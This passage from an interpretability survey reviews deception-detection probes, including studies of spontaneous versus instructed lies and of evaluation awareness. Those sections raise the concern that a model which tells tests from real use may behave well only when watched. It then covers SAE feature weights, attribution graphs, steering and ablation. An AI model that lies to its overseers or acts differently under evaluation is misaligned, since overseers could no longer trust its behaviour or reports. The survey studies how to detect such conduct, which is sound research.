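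The two studies judge probes by different standards. Gupta and colleagues count a wrong answer in "Wrong Answers Only" as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count a wrong answer from a flat-earther as a lie. A perfect detector of false statements would flag both answers, and a perfect detector of the intention to deceive would probably flag neither. Developers have to decide which kind of detector they want before they can say that a probe has made a mistake.

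### Lies that nobody asked for

A monitor has to catch lies that nobody told the model to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, or to deceive by making something up or leaving something out. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it did.

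Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 98.0 percent of instructed cases, with honest and deceptive responses weighted equally. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 89.3 percent on spontaneous cases, not far below the 93.4 percent for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception. Instructed lies are therefore a usable substitute for spontaneous ones in training if the probe only needs to give a yes-or-no answer.

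They are a poor substitute for identifying the kind of deception. When the probes had to choose between "fabrication", "omission" and "honest" for spontaneous responses, their accuracy was as follows:

| Training data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Instructed | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

Training on the spontaneous data worked well in the same network, so the low figures in the second row reflect a failure of the probe. Luikham suggests that the labels may partly explain the difference. Labels in the instructed data record what the prompt told the model to do, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, whereas labels in the spontaneous data depend on what the model said. The spontaneous labels are imperfect, since the judge agreed with a person only 85 percent of the time about fabrication and 82 percent about omission.

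The study covers one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios. It also found that directions taken from the last token of the prompt worked best for steering the model towards honesty or deception, even though probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception at that token (53 percent accuracy).

### The case for narrower probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) offer one response to these failures. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they argue that deception is several different things and that each needs its own probe. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, then trained a probe on each pair in Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten datasets.

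The standard honest-or-dishonest probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset in which models are pressured to deny facts they know.

The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data that produced the score. To check these choices, they divided each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, where chance would give 3, and it beat the standard probe for 12. So specialisation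 helps, but half of the probes were not especially good at detecting the kind of deception they were named for. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies barely differ from one another, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between their scores.

In one example, the system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the "overt lie" probe does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie. If so, this is another case of a probe failing to separate honesty from doing what the prompt asks, and a better training contrast fixed the problem.

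Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probe reads. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent. They take this as evidence that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says, but the label in this design records only which instruction the model received, so the instructions would matter most whatever the probes had learned. In one of Jayabahu's control experiments, probes distinguished deceptive instructions from honest ones even though the replies they read contained no answer that could be true or false.

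The strongest evidence that the problem does not lie in the network is that a probe trained and tested on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain something that distinguishes honest responses from deceptive ones in almost every dataset. It may differ between datasets, and some of it may be an artifact of how the researchers made each one.

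### Recognising a test

Developers also want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, since a model that can might behave well only during tests. Researchers have often studied this by training a probe to distinguish standard benchmark questions from messages that people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions have a distinctive format, with lettered options or carefully worded sums, so such a probe might detect only the format.

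Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled in the missing cells for Llama-3.1-8B. To get ordinary requests in benchmark format, she had a language model rewrite chatbot messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in a casual format, she used the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

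| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responds to format. It flagged nearly all of the rewritten messages, although their content came from ordinary use. Putting the messages into formal academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so tone does not explain the result.

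Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells learned the underlying difference between testing and ordinary use. But the probe could have learned to recognise messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot messages, whatever their format, because both groups of ordinary prompts come from it and none of the test prompts do. The casual test prompts are also an odd stand-in for tests, since the first line of a dialogue doesn't necessarily ask the model to do anything.

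Another of Devbunova's results supports this doubt. She gave the same probe 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests, and it classified none of them as a test. A probe that detected tests in general should have flagged at least some of them, unless the model itself does not represent them as tests.

A follow-up in June 2026, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, used Devbunova's four groups of prompts with a larger set of models. It tested the models' own judgements of whether a prompt was a test, instead of probes. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the four groups, close to guessing. It recognised most tests in benchmark format, but also mistook nearly all ordinary prompts in that format for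 tests. So reliance on format is a weakness of the models' own answers as well as of some probes.

Nayan and colleagues used probes on another dataset, in which models must say whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Rewriting the prompts lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe trained on the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. They conclude that the network still represents being tested even when it answers incorrectly. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction representing being tested also changed its behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not.

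These results show that something in the activations persists when a prompt is reworded and can affect the output, but it may not be awareness of being tested. Test prompts and ordinary prompts may also differ in subject matter, which rewording usually leaves unchanged. A small exploratory study in the same paper broke down the probe's direction in Gemma-3-1B into SAE features. No single feature matched the direction closely, and the features that differed most between tests and ordinary use mostly concerned formatting.

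Neither study trained a probe on all four groups and then tested it on examples of all four from new sources. If the probe still separated tests from ordinary use, the case for a general signal would be much stronger. If it failed, training a second probe on the new sources would help show whether the first had learned to recognise ShareGPT or the network has no general signal.

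## What the weights say a unit feeds

Researchers can partly tell from the weights whether a network uses what a unit detects, and they can read the weights without running the network on any input. Activations don't settle this for any kind of unit, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe detects.

Two units can fire on exactly the same inputs but feed different parts of the network. Suppose two units in an image classifier both fire on every photograph of a tram on rails and on nothing else, but one has strong weights to the category "tram" and the other to "railway track". Their activations fit the same labels, but the network uses one as evidence of a vehicle and the other as evidence of a track. Similarly, the curve neurons' connections supported the label "curve" over "clock".

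### Multiplying a direction by later weights

In a transformer, a unit with activation a adds a times its direction d to the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by a list of output weights u for each word in its vocabulary. The result is the word's logit, and words with higher logits get higher probabilities. Later units also read the stream, each through its own input weights e. The unit's direct contributions are therefore:

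- to a word's logit: a × (d·u)
- to a later unit's input: a × (d·e)

The unit promotes the word or excites the later unit if the product is positive, and suppresses the word or inhibits the later unit if it is negative. Researchers call this method the logit lens when it is applied to words.

For example, take a stream of only two numbers and a unit with direction (0.8, 0.6):

| What reads the stream | Its weights | Calculation | Score |
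|---|---|---|---|
| The word "loan" | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 | 1.1 |
| The word "river" | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A later unit for interest rates | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A later unit for fishing | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 | −0.5 |

Only the differences between words' scores affect their probabilities. "Loan" scores 0.9 more than "river", so at an activation of 3 the unit multiplies the odds of "loan" against "river" by e^2.7, or about 15. If these were the only two words, the unit would make "river" less likely, even though "river" has a positive score.

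Suppose this unit fires on the word "bank". The scores suggest that the network uses it to represent the financial kind of bank. Another unit that fires on "bank" but has the direction (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.2 for "loan" and 1.1 for "river", so it would need a different label. The weights don't show that the first unit fires only on financial banks. It might fire on every "bank", including riverbanks, and promote "loan" because the word usually has its financial meaning in the training text. To find out, we would have to run the network on sentences about riverbanks.

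### What sparse autoencoder features feed at different depths

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) took readings of this kind from SAE features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each feature's weights by four sets of the network's weights. Two of these sets belong to attention heads. An attention head compares a "query" computed at one position in the text with a "key" computed at each position up to that point, and copies the most information from the positions that match best.

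| Reading | Feature's weights | Network's weights | What the product indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input words | e | Word embeddings | Which words make the feature fire |
| Output words | d | Output weights | Which words the feature promotes |
| Queries | d | Query weights in the next layer | Where this position directs its attention |
| Keys | d | Key weights in the next layer | How much attention this position receives |

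A feature counts as "semantic" here if its ten highest-scoring words resemble one another, both in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and if its effect falls mostly on a few words. By the output-word reading, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model qualify, but that share falls from 50 to 10 percent as the cutoffs become stricter. The criteria can also admit features that aren't semantic, such as one that promotes "Ex", "EX", "exh" and similar strings, which share letters but no meaning.

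The pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs. In Gemma, the share of semantic features is high in the early layers, drops in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and exceeds 50 percent in the last layer. In the input-word reading, Llama's share is instead high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the network. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their designs. Gemma uses the same weights to read words in and to produce them, while Llama uses separate weights. A Gemma feature that recognises a word therefore also scores highly for promoting it, so many of Gemma's early "output" features probably recognise the word the model has just read.

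Features in the middle layers interact most strongly with the next layer's attention. In Gemma, features without a coherent set of output words generally interact with it more strongly than semantic features do, so a feature whose top words look random may still affect where the next layer gets its information.

To test the output-word reading on a running model, Liu and Deng ablated one semantic feature at a time on the text that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of its highest-scoring word. They tested up to 100 features per layer in eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for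 the non-semantic feature.

This comparison favours the semantic features. The word came from the semantic feature's list, so there was little reason to expect the other feature to affect it. The text was also the one that activated the semantic feature most, while the other feature only had to be active there. Matching the lengths of the two directions does not match their activations, and removing a weakly active feature changes little. The test also measured the size of each change but not its sign, so it does not confirm that the features promote their words. It does show that the weights can be used to identify a word that a feature affects, even when many layers separate the feature from the output. For features in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, which has more than 30 layers after it, the median change was 1.4.

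### Features that fire on one thing and promote another

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. A label based on only one of these facts would be misleading. Together, they suggest a feature for figurative wars, such as trade wars and bidding wars.

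The team compared three ways of labelling a unit: from the texts that activate it most, from the words its output weights make more likely, and from the words whose logits change most when the unit is amplified. They tested how well each label predicted the unit's triggers and its effects. In the trigger test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the unit activated more on average for the first five. In the effect test, a judge model read three sets of text, one written with the unit amplified and two with random other units amplified, and had to choose the set that matched the label, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

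For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, labels based on activating texts passed the test of effects 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for labels based on output weights and 55 percent for labels based on amplification. Labels based on activating texts did better on the test of triggers. For neurons in a Llama model, they passed 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for labels based on output weights. A label with no information would pass about half the time on neurons. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

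Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature's triggers and effects involve the same words. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that its output weights favour most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and recorded what happened to the highest-ranked word on the list:

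output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the word's probability, r is its rank among all the words the model could write next, and V is the vocabulary size.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

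One feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fires on "primary", and its output weights also favour "primary". But when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if it had just read "primary". The label "primary" is correct, but the output weights alone would have suggested that the feature makes the model write that word. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its output weights favour "hair", but none of the words that activate it most strongly are among those its output weights favour. With moderate amplification, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

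The reading fails for "primary" because it covers only the direct path to the output, and later layers also respond to what the unit adds. Suppose ten features fire in each of five later layers, and a path can either skip a layer or pass through one of its features. Then there are 11⁵ (about 161,000) paths from the unit to the output, not counting those through attention. The product of the unit's direction and the output weights describes only the direct path. This product is most useful near the end of the network, where fewer layers remain.

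### Features whose effects change with the prompt

Later layers can also give the same feature different effects on different prompts, even though its output weights never change. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of features in Gemma-2-2B: "value-like" features, which carry information such as a city's country, and "pointer-like" features, which help with an operation such as copying. A feature that helps the model copy a word from the prompt would need to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

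To find pointer-like features, the team used four tasks in which the answer depends at least partly on instructions or examples in the prompt. In one, the model reads a sequence of random words, sees the sequence again later and has to produce the word that followed it the first time. In three SAEs trained on layer 12, the team looked for features that fired on at least 90 percent of a task's prompts. They then removed each feature on up to 64 prompts and checked whether the logits changed in a consistent direction.

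Their 239 selections include some features more than once, because those features appeared in several tasks. Only three had one consistent direction of effect, and three more affected only a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns the team tested for. Yet the features mattered as a group. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average.

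The team's selection method makes varied effects likely, because a feature that fires on nearly every prompt in a task can't be specific to one answer. Consistent directions were no more common among the value-like features, since only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one. Their effects were more often confined to a few dimensions, in 14 to 36 percent of cases depending on the SAE. These results come from one middle layer of one small model, but in that layer a single list of promoted words would poorly describe almost all of the features tested.

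### Connections that the network never uses

Comparing one unit's weights with another's has a different problem, because nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that never fire on the same text. Researchers call these unused connections interference, and they can be large by chance. In a stream of 2,500 numbers, two random directions of length 1 have a dot product of about 0.02 in size. Among a million random features, about 60 would have a dot product above 0.08 with a given unit, so a real connection of that strength could easily go unnoticed.

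Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, met this problem at Anthropic with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest products were with features that had no clear link to games. The team then adjusted each product by how strongly the two features fire together:

adjusted weight = (average of aₛ × aₜ ÷ average of aₜ) × (dₛ·eₜ)

Here s is the earlier feature and t the later one. After this adjustment, many unrelated features dropped down the list, while another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top. But some connections with tiny products also rose to the top, so much of the new ranking comes from the activations. If features for trams and rails usually fire together, even a very small product between them could look important, and the weights would no longer be separate evidence. The adjustment also hides inhibition,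 because a feature rarely fires at the same time as one it silences.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, filter the connections without a collection of text. Their method, WeightLens, works on transcoder features and proceeds layer by layer:

1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the embedding of every word, and keep only the words with unusually high scores.
2. Do the same with every feature in earlier layers, and add the words that label the most strongly connected ones.
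3. Run each candidate word through the network on its own, and keep it only if the feature fires.

The first step is not enough on its own. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "all", but its strongest word connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. The second step finds the correct word through a feature in layer 18 that responds to "all" directly. Another feature fires on insects that live on plants, but its strongest connections include a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The last step removes the FAQ feature.

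This filter also removes connections that may be real. One feature in layer 3 fires on code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates the matplotlib feature in isolation, so WeightLens discards both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature. The researchers call the loss of "plots" and "plotted" a false negative, since the feature may need both the word and its context. WeightLens produced a description that passed the last step for 59 percent of features in GPT-2, 33 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Those descriptions matched or beat activation-based labels at predicting text that makes the feature fire, but were worse at covering everything it fires on.

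Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace which earlier words influence context-dependent features through attention. One feature in layer 12 fires on many unrelated words, but the words that contribute most to it through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature seems to respond to references to something already mentioned, which would be hard to guess from only the words it fires on.

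It is also unclear which connections a filter should keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several methods on a toy network where researchers know which weights the task needs. One method identified those weights best, but a different one gave the lowest error when the researchers removed all but the highest-ranked connections. This second method also ranked the interference weights by how much they helped, and kept the most useful ones. A connection can therefore improve a network's output without being part of the structure researchers want to find.

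### Following the connections on one prompt

An attribution graph avoids much of the interference by covering only one prompt. A feature that doesn't fire on that prompt contributes nothing, however large its weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives this as Anthropic's main reason for studying such graphs.

To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. They then run the original model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with these features. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values from this run, along with the factors that rescale the stream, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output. The result produces exactly the same output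 as the original model on that prompt. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ adds up every path from s to t that does not pass through another feature, including paths through the fixed attention patterns. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Longer routes appear in the graph as chains of connections.

In one example, an 18-layer test model correctly completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows a separate route from each of the last three words in the name. Features for "Digital", for instance, feed features that promote a word beginning with D, which feed one that promotes "DAG". Three features fire on "digital" in different contexts and spellings, and the researchers group them because only the first letter matters here. Their activations justify the label "digital",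 but on this prompt the model uses them to signal that the word starts with D. On a prompt about cameras, it might use the same features for something else.

The labels in a graph are uncertain. Features in the middle layers are hard to label from text alone, so their labels are also based on which other features they connect to. A mistake in one label can then affect the next. If a route has five features and each label has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, there is a 59 percent chance that all five are right. Some features also have more than one trigger. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one of the features grouped under his name fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

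The error terms are the part of the MLPs' output that the features don't reproduce. They have no incoming connections, so the graph can't show what caused them. Without the error terms and the fixed values, the largest transcoder for the test model predicted the same next word as the original model on only 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

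*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training such transcoders, gives more recent figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. About 95 percent of the input to the nodes in its graphs, weighted by each node's influence, comes from features or words, and the rest comes from error terms. About 80 percent of the influence that reaches the output never passes through an error term. The second figure is lower because errors accumulate along a route. If 95 percent of the influence avoided error terms at each of four steps, about 81 percent would avoid them over the whole route.

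Neither figure covers attention. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no effect in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and including them in the graphs. Another note from the same month describes how a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs through a different mechanism. Researchers check for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the two broadly agreed, with some exceptions.

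Even a complete graph can be hard to use. The team usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 percent, but the graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### Units that make sense only within a procedure

All these readings work best if people can name a unit's role without knowing the rest of the computation. The "strong feature hypothesis" is that this is true of the whole network, that everything the network computes consists of directions that each stand for one understandable thing, and that a long enough list of features would describe it completely.

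Critics point out that ordinary programs contain parts that don't fit this picture. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a count that it needs to work but that doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network had a unit for such a count, the texts that activate it might look unrelated and its output words random, and someone who examined the unit alone would probably call it uninterpretable. The pointer-like features may be a mild case of this, since they matter to copying but their output words would not show that.

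Naming a unit can also leave most of how it works unexplained. A unit that fires on Arabic text might depend only on the alphabet, in which case it should fire on Persian too, or it might depend on Arabic grammar. Its output weights could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to trace its inputs or test it on Persian to tell which.

Some of the information in a network may not be stored in any one unit. A chess program can select a move because a search through thousands of continuations found better positions after that move than after another. The program has a variable for the chosen move, but the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search. Similarly, many separate learned responses might together steer a network's behavior toward a goal, even if no unit represents that goal.

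These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not how common exceptions are in trained networks. They don't undermine the weaker claim that many concepts correspond to directions, which considerable evidence supports. Like the search for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP, they are a reason not to conclude much from failing to find a unit.

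## Changing a unit and watching what follows

A unit's weights show what it could influence, but not how much that influence matters on a given input. To find out, researchers run the network, change the unit's value partway through and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. If the unit stands for trams and the network uses it that way, the output should change as if a tram had appeared or disappeared.

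### Three ways to change a value

Suppose a unit has activation a on some input and contributes a × d to its layer's activations x. To give it a new value c, a researcher replaces x with

x + (c − a)d

and lets the later layers run as usual. The three common interventions differ mainly in the choice of c:

| Intervention | New value c | What should follow if the label "tram" is right |
|---|---|---|
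| Ablation | Zero | The network no longer recognises trams but still recognises buses |
| Steering | A value the researcher picks, often a large one | The network answers "tram" for an empty street |
| Interchange | The unit's value on another input | An empty street with the value from a tram photograph gets the answer "tram" |

Ablation can fail to change the output even when the label is right, because other units may carry the same information. Steering can overcome this with a large enough value, but the unit may never take such a value on real inputs. An interchange intervention uses only values from real inputs, and it tests a more exact prediction.

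Huang and colleagues, who checked the automatic labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, explain the method with the sentence "The year after 2023 is". Suppose a neuron has the label "years". The test goes as follows, with invented activations:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is". It answers "2001", and the neuron's activation is 0.4.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is". It answers "2024", and the neuron's activation is 1.9.
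3. Run the second sentence again, but set the neuron to 0.4 at the same position in the text.
4. Read the new answer.

If the answer is now "2001", the neuron carries the year and later layers use it. If the answer is still "2024", the swap made no difference. An answer such as "2020" would mean the neuron affects the result without carrying the whole year. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of sentences and report how often the answer matches the prediction, a rate called interchange intervention accuracy.

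A failed swap doesn't always mean the label is wrong. A neuron that detects whether a year is present, but not which year, would have about the same activation on both sentences, so swapping the values would do nothing. To test that version of the label, a researcher could swap in the value from "The year after college is", which should make the model less likely to answer with a year. Huang and colleagues regard success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, and each failure as only reducing confidence in it.

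### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Earlier SAE work had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would still produce understandable features in a model this large. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, although 65 percent of them never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

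The team chose four features with straightforward labels for close study, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare each label with about 1,000 passages on which the feature fired, using this scale:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the tokens that activate the feature |
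| 2 | Loosely related to those tokens, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |

Nearly all the passages that strongly activated the bridge feature referred to the bridge. Weaker activations also came from passages about similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

The feature also passed a version of the cross-form test. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. On every sentence, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. A feature for the English words "Golden Gate" would have failed both tests. These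 results are weaker evidence about sensitivity, because few references to the bridge are clearer than an encyclopedia's opening sentence.

Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times the highest activation they had recorded for it, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also fixed a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The model normally answered "Walk", but it suggested walking across the bridge. The researchers had named both features using only text that activated them, and then steered on prompts where the features were inactive, so the effects could have failed to match the labels.

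### A feature for errors in code

The team tested another feature against several possible labels. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, which fits "misspelling", "error in Python" and "error in code". It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme programs, but not on "rihgt" in ordinary English directions. It fired on division by zero and on a function call with an invalid value, neither of which contains a misspelling. The team settled on "a broad variety of errors in code", without claiming that the feature detects all such errors.

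Steering gave results that fit this label. Setting the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. When the researchers also added a Python prompt to the end of the text, the model rewrote the program correctly, but this result depended on the exact wording.

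A narrower label, "an error message comes next", also fits most of these results. The published tests show code that someone is about to run or compile, where a mistake normally leads to an error message. The English directions contain no code, but they also give no reason to expect an error message. Tests on faulty code in a textbook or a code review, where no error message would follow, could distinguish the two labels.

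A feature for addition gave a more exact result. It fired on the names of functions that add their inputs, and on functions that call another function to do the adding. When the researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and fixed the feature at five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Many features could make a model talk more about arithmetic, but few would change this answer from 2 to 3.

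### Ordinary activations and extreme values

Critics of the paper objected that its labels describe only each feature's strongest activations. By the paper's own scale, the median text on which the bridge feature fires is irrelevant to the bridge. The steering experiment set the feature to ten times the highest value the researchers had recorded. If a typical activation is a tenth of the maximum, that is about 100 times the typical value. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the feature does most of the time.

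Defenders replied that strong activations matter more, because removing them harms the model's predictions more than removing weak ones. They suggested weighting each activation by its size, much as the team studying curve neurons had done. Suppose the feature fires 900 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 50 on references to the bridge. The median activation is on unrelated text, but references to the bridge account for 85 percent of the total activation (5,000 of 5,900). Templeton and colleagues also expected very weak activations to mean little, and noted that setting them to zero barely affects how well an SAE reconstructs the network's activations.

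One defender nevertheless saw a problem with ignoring weak activations, because later parts of the network may combine them. For example, a model might represent deception through weak activations of several features with unrelated labels. As evidence against this possibility, the defender cited the experiment in which suppressing the code-error feature made the model overlook an error. But that experiment set the feature to a large negative value, which an SAE feature never takes naturally. Removing only the feature's weak activations would have been a better test.

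Ablation avoids such extreme values because it sets a feature to zero, which is where SAE features are on most text. Templeton and colleagues used it on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They removed each active feature in turn and measured the change in the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects had the labels Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the concepts a person would need to work out the answer.

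Activation strength alone would have been a poor guide to these features, since 69 others fired more strongly than the Lakers feature. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as their labels would predict. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, ablation mostly identified features for the words in the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps in between.

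### Blinding a game-playing agent to one hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic ablation experiment and counted the mistakes that followed. Their network was trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates new levels at random, so the network can't succeed by memorising them. Without ablation, the network failed about 1 level in 200.

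The researchers looked for directions in the network's third layer that strongly affected its estimate of its chances of success. They labelled the directions by the parts of the screen that activated them most. One seemed to detect buzzsaws and another enemies moving left. To remove a direction v of length 1, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

x − (x·v)v

instead of x. This permanently blinds the next layer to anything along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

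| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the "buzzsaw" direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the "enemy moving left" direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A general drop in performance would have been much weaker evidence, because removing almost anything a network needs makes it perform worse. The first edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common. If it had simply made the agent clumsier, the other kinds of failure should have risen too. A similar rise would have brought failures from left-moving enemies to about 5.5 percent and from right-moving ones to about 4 percent, but they were 0.16 and 0.08 percent. A rise in buzzsaw failures without a rise in these others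 is what one would expect if the label "buzzsaw" is correct.

The other edit was less selective. Failures from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97 per 10,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and then hit it after it turned. The direction could also respond somewhat to enemies moving right, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

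The agent could also still partly avoid buzzsaws after the buzzsaw edit. The edit raised failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39 percent of the 31.8-point increase from making buzzsaws invisible. The researchers repeated the edit but could not raise this share much above 50 percent without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

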